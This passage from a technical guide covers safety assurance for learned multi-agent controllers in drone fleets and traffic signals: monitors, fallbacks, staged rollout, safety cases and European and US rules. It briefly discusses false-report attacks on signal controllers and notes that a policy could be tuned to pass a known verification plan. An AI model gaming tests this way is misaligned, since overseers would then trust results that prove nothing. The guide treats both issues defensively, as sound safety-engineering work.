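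At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of up to 30 metres, the monitor needs to switch 110 metres before the boundary. The drone travels 30 metres during the delay and 50 metres while braking, and the other 30 metres cover the position error. If the monitor switched at the boundary, the drone would stop 80 metres outside it, even if its position were known exactly. At 25 metres per second the required distance rises to 146 metres, so the monitor needs to calculate it from the current speed or assume the top speed.

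Two such drones approaching head-on each need 80 metres to stop. To stay at least 100 metres apart, they have to start recovering by the time they are 260 metres apart, or 320 if each position can be wrong by 30 metres. But a monitor that always switched at 260 metres would also interrupt the two drones in the first section, which cross safely 144 metres apart. A better monitor predicts what would happen if the learned controller continued until the next check and the recovery function then took over. If the drones would come within 100 metres of each other, the monitor switches immediately; otherwise, it lets the learned controller continue.

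The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard advises designers to minimise false triggers, which undermine users' confidence, and to treat repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. A tester should therefore count recoveries as well as collisions, because a fleet that avoids every near mid-air collision only through repeated interventions by its monitors has a poor policy.

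The monitor also needs protection from unassured data, which Nagarajan and colleagues warn could corrupt it. If the policy and the monitor use the same satellite receiver, one false position can cause errors in both. The 30-metre margin above would not cover the 50-metre drift in the earlier test plan. The designer could enlarge the margin to 50 metres, which would cause more false triggers, or give the monitor a second source of position data.

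### Choosing a fallback when detectors fail

A junction's fallback controller has the same problem if it uses the same detectors as the learned one. The table gives average travel times in seconds at the single Tempe junction in *Sim2Signal*. With working detectors, the average was about 150 to 160 seconds for both learned controllers and max-pressure. The fixed-time controller gives each phase 30 seconds in turn and uses no detectors.

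| Chance that each detector fails | PressLight (learned) | DQN (learned) | Max-pressure | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 | 154 | 273 | 198 |
| 20% | 169 | 154 | 269 | 198 |
| 50% | 236 | 155 | 401 | 198 |
| 70% | 425 | 370 | 504 | 198 |

An agency using PressLight should keep it at the 20% level and switch to the fixed plan at the 50% level, where switching saves 38 seconds per trip. Max-pressure is not a suitable fallback because it reads the same broken sensors, and switching to it at the 50% level would add 165 seconds per trip.

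Max-pressure does so badly because a phase whose incoming detectors are stuck at zero can never have positive pressure, so it gets no green while any other phase has positive pressure. In the three-junction Cologne network, a 5% chance of failure raised max-pressure's average travel time from about 70 seconds to 1,257, compared with 169 for the fixed plan.

Other data partly support the lesson. Li and colleagues, who built the MDRC repair system, tested max-pressure on five datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou. With half the sensors missing and no repair, trips took 1.9 to 3.3 times as long under max-pressure as under a fixed plan. With only a quarter missing, max-pressure still beat the fixed plan on three of the five datasets.

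The Tempe switching point does not apply everywhere. Even at that junction, DQN still beat the fixed plan at the 50% level. Across the ten networks in *Sim2Signal*, the fixed plan beat PressLight on four at the 5% level, three at 20%, six at 50% and all ten at 70%, although once by only a second. An agency should therefore base its switching rule on the detector tests at its own site.

It also need not be certain before it switches. Suppose staff at the Tempe junction know that the failure level is either 20% or 70%, but not which. Changing to the fixed plan costs 198 − 169 = 29 seconds per trip in the first case and saves 425 − 198 = 227 in the second. The change is worthwhile on average if the chance of the worse case exceeds

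$$\frac{29}{29+227} \approx 11\%$$

Actuated control, the fallback in the earlier requirements, also uses detectors. It can still work if the equipment identifies the failed detectors and gives their phases a fixed green time in every cycle. But a detector stuck at zero may go unnoticed, so the corridor also needs a fixed-time plan for when staff can't tell which detectors to trust.

### How good is the fixed plan?

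The Cologne attack seems to support keeping the learned controller instead. With twenty false vehicles per lane, the average waiting time was 27.2 seconds under the learned controller and 38.9 seconds under a fixed plan, so switching would have added almost 12 seconds. An attacker who could trigger the fallback would do more harm that way than with the false reports.

Saleh and colleagues do not describe how they timed the fixed plan, and better timing could reverse the result. A plan with 30% less waiting would have matched the attacked controller, and published results for fixed plans vary by more than that. In the incident study by Nguyen and colleagues, a fixed plan took 76 seconds on a three-junction Cologne network and beat every learned controller. The generic plan in *Sim2Signal* took 169 seconds, also on a three-junction Cologne network. The two studies may have used different traffic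 and vehicle settings, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

A simple calculation shows how much timing can matter. If traffic arrives evenly and every queue clears during its green, the average delay at a fixed-time signal is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{C\,(1-g/C)^2}{2\,(1-q/s)}$$

where $C$ is the length of the full cycle, $g$ is the green time, $q$ is the arrival rate and $s$ is the rate at which a queue discharges. Suppose a main road carries 700 vehicles an hour and a side street 200, each can discharge 1,800 an hour, and every change takes 3 seconds.

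| Plan | Main-road green | Side-street green | Main-road delay | Side-street delay | Average per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal greens | 30 s | 30 s | 16.1 s | 11.0 s | 15.0 s |
| Greens matched to traffic | 26 s | 8 s | 4.0 s | 14.4 s | 6.3 s |

Retiming cuts the average delay by more than half without a detector or a neural network. Real gains may be smaller because traffic arrives unevenly and pedestrians may need more than 8 seconds to cross. An agency should still retime its fixed plan before using it to judge a learned controller. It should also keep retiming the plan as traffic changes, because drivers will depend on it when the other control methods have failed.

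A fixed plan guarantees every phase a green once per cycle, while a learned controller under attack may leave one approach waiting for several minutes. If the longest wait exceeds its limit, the agency may have to switch to the fixed plan even if the average wait rises. It could instead stop using vehicle reports from the suspect approach and keep the learned controller running on detector data, if the developer has trained it to work that way.

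### Many agents switching at once

If a detector keeps failing and recovering, a simple switching rule could move a junction back and forth between the learned and fallback controllers, which Nagarajan and colleagues call *chattering*. One remedy is to leave learned control as soon as the detector fails but return only after, say, 15 minutes of good data.

A shared cause, such as a failed server, can make every junction switch to its fixed plan at the same time. Fixed plans on a corridor rely on *offsets*, the delays between greens at successive junctions that let platoons pass without stopping. If each junction starts its plan when it switches, the offsets will be wrong, so the junctions need a common clock. The queues at the time of the switch may also be too long for the fixed plans to clear, so some test runs should start with the roads nearly full.

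A partial switch poses a separate problem because the remaining learned agents may never have trained beside a fixed-time neighbour. Four junctions have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of learned and fallback control, 15 of which have at least one junction on fallback. Testing those 15 with eight traffic patterns and five trained teams takes 600 runs, or about 19 minutes on the 32-core computer used in earlier examples. If one combination performs badly, the agency can require the whole corridor to switch together.

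Drones also need a rule for simultaneous recovery. If two drones on a collision course both climb, they repeat the coordination failure their learned policies were meant to avoid. Assigning one to climb and the other to descend solves this for a pair, but the descending drone may fly into the path of a third. Fleet tests should trigger the recovery functions of neighbouring drones simultaneously, and then those of all ten drones.

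### Releasing a controller in stages

*Shadow running* is an easy way to try a learned controller on live data. The learned controller receives the data and makes requests, but the existing controller keeps running the signals. Engineers can count missing decisions, forbidden requests and the times the monitor would have intervened. They can't measure the benefit to traffic, because the queues result from the existing controller's decisions. If the learned controller requests an end to a green after 20 seconds and the existing controller holds it for 40, the learned controller next receives data on queues that its own decision would not have produced.

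A *hardware-in-the-loop* trial adds the real signal equipment. In the MDRC trial described earlier, the roadside computer also checked each recommended phase and its timing before passing it to the signal controller. The system missed 69 of its one-second decisions. If consecutive, these misses would leave the junction without instructions for more than a minute. Such a trial should therefore deliberately withhold instructions to confirm that the signal controller switches to its fallback on time.

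For the hypothetical four-junction corridor, the stages might be as follows.

| Stage | What runs the street signals | What to learn | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | Existing controller; the learner runs a bench rig | Whether limits and fallback work with real equipment | Any conflicting greens, or a change-over longer than 10 seconds |
| Shadow running | Existing controller | How the learner responds to live data | Frequent forbidden requests or monitor alarms |
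| One junction | Learner at one, existing controller at three | Effects on real traffic | Any wait over 180 seconds |
| Two neighbouring junctions | Learner at two, existing controller at two | Effects of messages and platoons | Queues that block the road between them |
| Whole corridor | Learner at all four | Coordination, and simultaneous fallback at a quiet hour | Any of the above |

Moving to the next stage should depend on evidence rather than a scheduled date. A rough formula for the number of days needed under each controller is $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the normal day-to-day variation in delay and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. If delay varies by 10% from day to day, reliably detecting a 5% improvement takes 16 × 2² = 64 days with each controller. A one-week trial can reveal a serious fault, but it is too short to detect a small improvement. Alternating the controllers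 daily keeps a change of season or a school holiday from distorting the comparison.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. Al Rafi and colleagues note that earlier deployment projects usually tested a complete system at a single site, which makes it hard to tell which improvement helped. If an agency installs a new policy, a repair model and better detectors on the same day, it won't know which to remove when delays rise.

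*Rollback* means restoring the previous version of the learned controller, whereas a fallback replaces it with a different kind of controller. The agency has to store the whole previous version, including the mask, detector settings and any repair model, because old weights may not work with new settings. It should also rehearse the rollback. Agents that share parameters would normally all receive an update together, so a flaw would reach every junction or drone at once. Updating one agent first limits the damage, but the tester then has to check that the old and new versions work together.

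According to Nagarajan and colleagues, one aim of the second edition of F3269 is to let developers upgrade the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification. This works only while the monitor's assumptions hold. If a retrained policy flies at 25 metres per second and the monitor still switches 110 metres from the boundary, the drone could stop 36 metres outside its approved airspace.

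## Building the safety case and seeking approval

Even a small change, such as a higher top speed, can undo a monitor's protection, so whoever approves the fleet needs to know which assumptions the monitor depends on and who checks that they still hold. A *safety case* records both. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

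A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "no vehicle on this corridor waits longer than 180 seconds". *Evidence* is a test result, a calculation or an inspection record. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim. A thousand simulations with no wait over 180 seconds support the claim about the corridor only if the simulated detectors match the installed ones and the cabinet runs the same software that was tested. Both conditions are also claims that need evidence.

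In safety engineering, a *defeater* is a fact that would invalidate the argument. The table lists a defeater for each of four claims about the hypothetical corridor.

| Claim | Why it should hold | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens never persist | The conflict monitor switches the junction to flashing lights, whatever the agent requests | Bench tests; inspection of the monitor's list | Someone changed a phase and did not update the list |
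| The first car at any red waits at most 180 seconds | A timer intervenes by 144 seconds | Calculation; bench tests | Longer clearance times, or an extra phase |
| Cars farther back also wait at most 180 seconds | The policy gives each approach enough green | Simulations with false reports and failed detectors | Demand above the tested range |
| The junction leaves learned control within 10 seconds of a second detector failure | The equipment notices when a detector stops sending data | Simulations of all 120 pairs | A detector stuck at zero, which still sends data |

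The first two arguments remain valid after retraining because they do not depend on the policy. The third depends almost entirely on the policy, so a new policy needs new simulations. Stuck detectors, the defeater in the last row, are a common fault, so the developer has to find a way to recognise them or narrow the claim to silent detectors.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such arguments for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

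The example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods past eight unsafe zones and an obstacle. A single learning agent receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

| Stage | What changes for reinforcement learning | The vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Nothing | Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions; spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones; collide in at most 10% of missions |
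| 2. Safety requirements | They describe sequences of actions, so they overlap with the requirements for the whole system | The stage 1 requirements carry over unchanged, because the policy has full control |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace data sets | Random positions in training; a separate team plans extra trials that start near the obstacle |
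| 4. Model learning | The reward function goes into the development log | A reward for getting closer to the goal, with penalties for collisions and unsafe zones |
| 5. Verification | The tests follow the new verification plan | 500 random trials, 250 near the obstacle and a mathematical model built from 5,000 more |
| 6. Deployment | The log of errors has to cover sequences of states | Not reached |

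Stage 2 changes because a developer can learn little about safety from a single action. A developer can require an image classifier to miss no more than a set share of pedestrians, and check each image. But whether it is safe to end a green light after 12 seconds depends on what the signal does next and who is waiting.

Stage 3 changes most because AMLAS requires training data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data, usually in a simulator. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the same four properties to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics and cover the operating environment, its inputs have to resemble those of the deployed system, and training has to revisit some situations often enough. A signal agent's training data would fail the relevance requirement if the simulated detectors covered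 the whole lane but the real ones covered only 20 metres.

The developers must not see the verification plan while they build the system. Otherwise they could tune the policy to pass it, even unintentionally.

AMLAS-RL takes the system's safety requirements as correct, so developers need another method to find the hazards behind them. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an established hazard analysis to do this. The analyst divides the agent's task into subtasks, identifies unsafe actions and works out how they could lead to a loss. The developer then changes the training to prevent those losses, and the analyst repeats the process. The paper's worked example is a single drone that navigates and lands.

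### What the vehicle's results support

The vehicle passed the developers' own tests, then struggled in the trials that started near the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps in any mission | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
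| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements near the obstacle and that its developers should return to stage 3. This shows the value of targeted tests, since the vehicle would have passed if it had been tested only with random trials.

The random trials are also weaker evidence than they look. With 500 trials, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate from about 56.5% to 65%. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would pass the test about a third of the time. The requirement for unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the researchers compared it with an average of 15.5 steps, which could include missions that last far longer than 20.

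As printed, the paper's reward function subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points. Two of the properties for the mathematical model swap reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The reported results suggest that these errors are in the text, not the software. In a real safety case, an independent reviewer should translate every formula back into words and compare it with the requirement.

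### From one agent to a team

Suppose two identical drones approach a crossing point at right angles, each 600 metres from it and flying at 20 metres per second. In a test against a drone that holds its speed, either one slows to 15 metres per second and passes 120 metres from the other drone. The claim "this drone stays at least 100 metres from any drone that holds its speed" is therefore true of both in this situation. When they meet each other, both slow to 15 metres per second, so they reach the crossing point at the same time and collide.

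Both claims are still true, but each assumes that the other drone holds its speed, and neither does. A team's safety case must therefore also claim that every agent behaves as its teammates' claims assume. Engineers call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*. A rule that the drone with the lower serial number keeps its speed would make the assumptions compatible, and the developer would then need evidence that the trained policies follow the rule, including when messages arrive late.

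The safety argument can easily become circular if it treats drone A as safe because B follows the separation rule, and B as following the rule because A does. One way to avoid this is to argue forward in time. If both drones start a safe distance apart, and both following the rule up to any given second ensures that both follow it for the next, then they follow it throughout. This argument fails if either drone is compromised, so the developer has to argue that case separately.

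Testing each of the fleet's 45 pairs of drones and adding up the results would take far more testing than simulating the whole fleet. If each pair has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near mid-air collision per day, the chance for the fleet is at most 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%. To bring the fleet's limit down to 1 in 1,000, each pair would have to stay below 1 in 45,000, which takes about 135,000 clean days of testing per pair to show. Simulating the whole fleet for 3,000 clean days supports the same claim. The pair tests would also miss cases in which a third drone forces the first two together, unless all ten were flying.

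Mathematical proof has a related limit. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used Reluplex, an early tool for verifying neural networks, to check ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Such a proof covers every input in a region, which no set of tests can do, but it applies only to one network's output at one moment. A claim that drones will stay separated also has to cover how other learning drones respond and how the whole group moves over the following minute.

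AMLAS-RL would need additions at every stage to cover a team. The table sketches them.

| Stage | Addition for a team |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Hazards that no single agent causes, such as a queue that blocks the next junction |
| 2. Safety requirements | Limits for the team, and what each agent may assume about the others |
| 3. Data management | Plans that vary the number of agents, their software versions and lost messages, and include failed members |
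| 4. Model learning | A record of which agents share a reward or parameters |
| 5. Verification | Starting situations in which the agents' choices conflict; a trained attacker in each position |
| 6. Deployment | Logs from all agents on a common clock |

The common clock matters because one drone's log would show only a sensible decision to slow down. An investigator needs both logs, aligned to within a fraction of a second, to see that both drones made this decision at the same time.

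Software updates also affect more of the safety argument than in a single-agent system. Replacing one junction's policy means reassessing the claims about neighbouring junctions, even though their own policies have not changed.

### What a clean test run proves

Most safety cases for learned controllers include a long run without a failure. The calculation that gave 3 million flight hours for SORA's ground target also works in reverse. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

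$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In MDRC's hardware run at one junction, none of the 32,319 recommendations was outside the signal plan. The formula gives an upper limit of about 9 in 100,000, which at one decision per second would still mean up to about eight such recommendations a day.

Even this is optimistic, because the decisions were not independent. A junction's queues hardly change from one second to the next, so the software receives nearly the same input hundreds of times. A fault that causes one bad recommendation will probably cause more until conditions change. The run lasted about nine hours, so it supports a limit of about eight *episodes* of failure a day. Eight one-minute episodes would produce 480 forbidden recommendations.

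Some causes of failure, such as snow or a football match, vary only from day to day. For these, the whole run is a single trial. With $n = 1$, the exact formula gives a limit of 95%, so the run provides almost no evidence about them. A hundred days without a failure, chosen to represent the year, would lower the limit to about 3%. Running four neighbouring junctions at once does not cut the time needed to a quarter, because they share weather, traffic and often a policy.

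What counts as one trial therefore depends on the claim. It is one encounter if the claim is about a drone encounter, but one trained team if the claim is that a supplier's training recipe produces safe teams. If five teams are tested and all pass, up to 45% of the teams from that recipe could still fail. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 teams, all of which pass. An agency can avoid this problem by approving one frozen team, but the problem returns each time the supplier retrains.

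A run with failures is still usable, but one failure in $n$ trials raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. Retesting until a run has no failures invalidates the calculation. A policy that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If a supplier retrains it 13 times without improving it and tests every version, the chance that at least one of the 14 passes is just over one half. The safety case should therefore list every attempt.

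### Learning assurance in European aviation

Aviation regulators normally approve software based on evidence that traces each part of the code to a requirement and to a test that covers it. The code that runs a neural network is short and generic, and the network's behaviour comes from its trained weights. *Learning assurance*, a concept from EASA, therefore extends the evidence to the data and the training process.

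Conventional development follows a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down one side and tests becoming broader up the other. EASA's version is a W. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest guidance, explains that the first V covers the data, scenarios and knowledge that shape the model, and the second covers its implementation in the aircraft. The second V is needed because a model can change when it moves to a small flight computer. If a policy gives two actions values of −108.2 and −108.4 and the computer rounds both to −108, the choice between them becomes arbitrary.

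The applicant also has to define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the learned part is meant to work. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA expects evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout this domain, including under rare combinations of conditions. EASA also expects a measurable limit on how much performance may drop on new data. Testing alone cannot meet these objectives because no finite set of tests can establish correctness for every possible input.

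EASA does not specify the tools for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes first describing how people will use the system, then defining its operating conditions and dividing it into functions, and finally setting the domain for the learned part. For the delivery fleet, the first step might describe parcel flights on one route, and the last might limit the learned controller to speed changes, five neighbours within 500 metres and position errors of up to 30 metres. A team's domain should also state how many drones may fly and which software versions may mix.

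Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into this framework because a policy, unlike an image classifier, influences the data it later receives. If a new separation policy brakes more often than the old one, it changes the spacing of the traffic behind it, so encounters recorded under the old policy may no longer represent those that occur under the new one.

### How far the European rules have got

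EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover *supervised* and *unsupervised* learning, the latter of which finds patterns in data without known answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the framework would extend to reinforcement learning later, and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply it to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). As of 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

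Another gap is that NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's automation scale (EASA, 2026). At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A learned controller can be designed to stay at the lower levels. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that advises human controllers, never communicates with pilots, and keeps a fixed policy during the trial. A safety case for this agent is much easier to make than one for ten drones that adjust their own speeds. One supervisor could hardly watch all 45 pairs of drones and intervene within seconds, and EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The fleet probably belongs at Level 3, which would put it outside the first proposal, as does its learning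 method.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026, covers both gaps. EASA (2026) announced that the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 systems, and invited comments until 12 August. A concept paper is not a rule, and Issue 02, the previous edition from 2024, states that it does not constitute "definitive or detailed guidance", though EASA may refer to it in individual projects.

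The proposed issue, as mefby describes it, contains ideas that matter for drone teams. Applicants would have to justify the completeness of their training *scenarios* as well as their training data, which resembles the change that AMLAS-RL makes at stage 3. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent system replaces the human monitor. This sounds close to run-time assurance, so a fleet that already has independent monitors would have some of what it needs.

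The third idea, *net safety benefit*, is more contentious. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This avoids penalising a controller that prevents more accidents than it causes. But the size of the benefit depends on the baseline, as it does for signals. A learned separation controller will look better compared with drones that have no way to avoid each other than with drones that follow a simple priority rule.

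### Industry standards and the US rules

EASA's guidance also relies on standards that industry groups write. The main one for AI, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, comes from a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (June 2026) listed the standard's publication as planned for the end of 2026. A developer who wants to use the standard should first check whether the published scope includes reinforcement learning, and agree with the regulator on what compliance will be accepted as evidence of.

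The FAA has concentrated on learning from individual applications, while EASA has started with general guidance. An applicant in the United States may therefore get an answer sooner, but is less able to predict it.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. The rule would let a manufacturer declare that its drone meets FAA-accepted standards instead of going through full aircraft certification. The evidence required for a learned controller would depend largely on those standards. Operators would also coordinate flight plans in advance to keep drones apart, which would leave a learned controller with fewer conflicts to resolve. Because the proposal can change, a safety case should cite the version of the rule that applies on the date of the application.

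### Traffic signals under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly to traffic signals. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a *safety component* in the management and operation of road traffic. For aviation, including drones, EASA is turning the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules, starting with NPA 2025-07.

The duties for such systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval in June to changes to the Act, which move this date to 2 December 2027. The duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. The supplier of a traffic system checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

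The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, but it is not obvious whether a signal agent qualifies. If a separate signal controller and conflict monitor prevent every dangerous combination of lights, a supplier could argue that a failure of the agent causes only delay. The argument is weaker beside a railway crossing, where a badly timed green can leave cars on the tracks. An agency should ask for the supplier's reasoning at each site and keep it in the safety case, since that reasoning depends on the same equipment limits as the first claim in the corridor table.

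### Evidence about learning or limits in the equipment

Road agencies mostly rely on the equipment to keep signals safe, whichever policy chooses the phases. A junction with 12 vehicle movements has 66 pairs of movements, and an engineer can check each pair on the conflict monitor's list by hand. A small town can afford this check, and the supplier can retrain the agent every month without reopening this part of the safety case.

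There are good reasons to require more evidence in aviation. A drone in flight has no fallback as simple as a traffic signal's flashing red, and its dangerous situations cannot be reduced to a list of 66 pairs. Evidence about training also covers faults, such as backdoors, that limits and tests are unlikely to reveal.

Process evidence is indirect, so a developer can document every training run and still produce two drones that both slow down when they meet. It is also expensive, and the paperwork may take effort that would be better spent simulating encounters.

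Monitors reduce the need for process evidence but do not remove it. Suppose a drone policy issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, one gets through about once in a million hours. If a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a false position that also misleads the monitor, one gets through about every 10,000 hours. The safety case then depends more on evidence that the policy and the monitor do not fail together than on either failure rate.

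Traffic signals would also benefit from parts of aviation's approach. Equipment limits deal well with conflicting greens, but they do little about a queue that grows back through three junctions because four agents have learned to pass traffic to one another. An agency could address this without a full aviation process by requiring the training and verification plans from stage 3 of AMLAS-RL, withholding the verification plan from the supplier until the policy is frozen, and asking for all the results, including those from failed versions.
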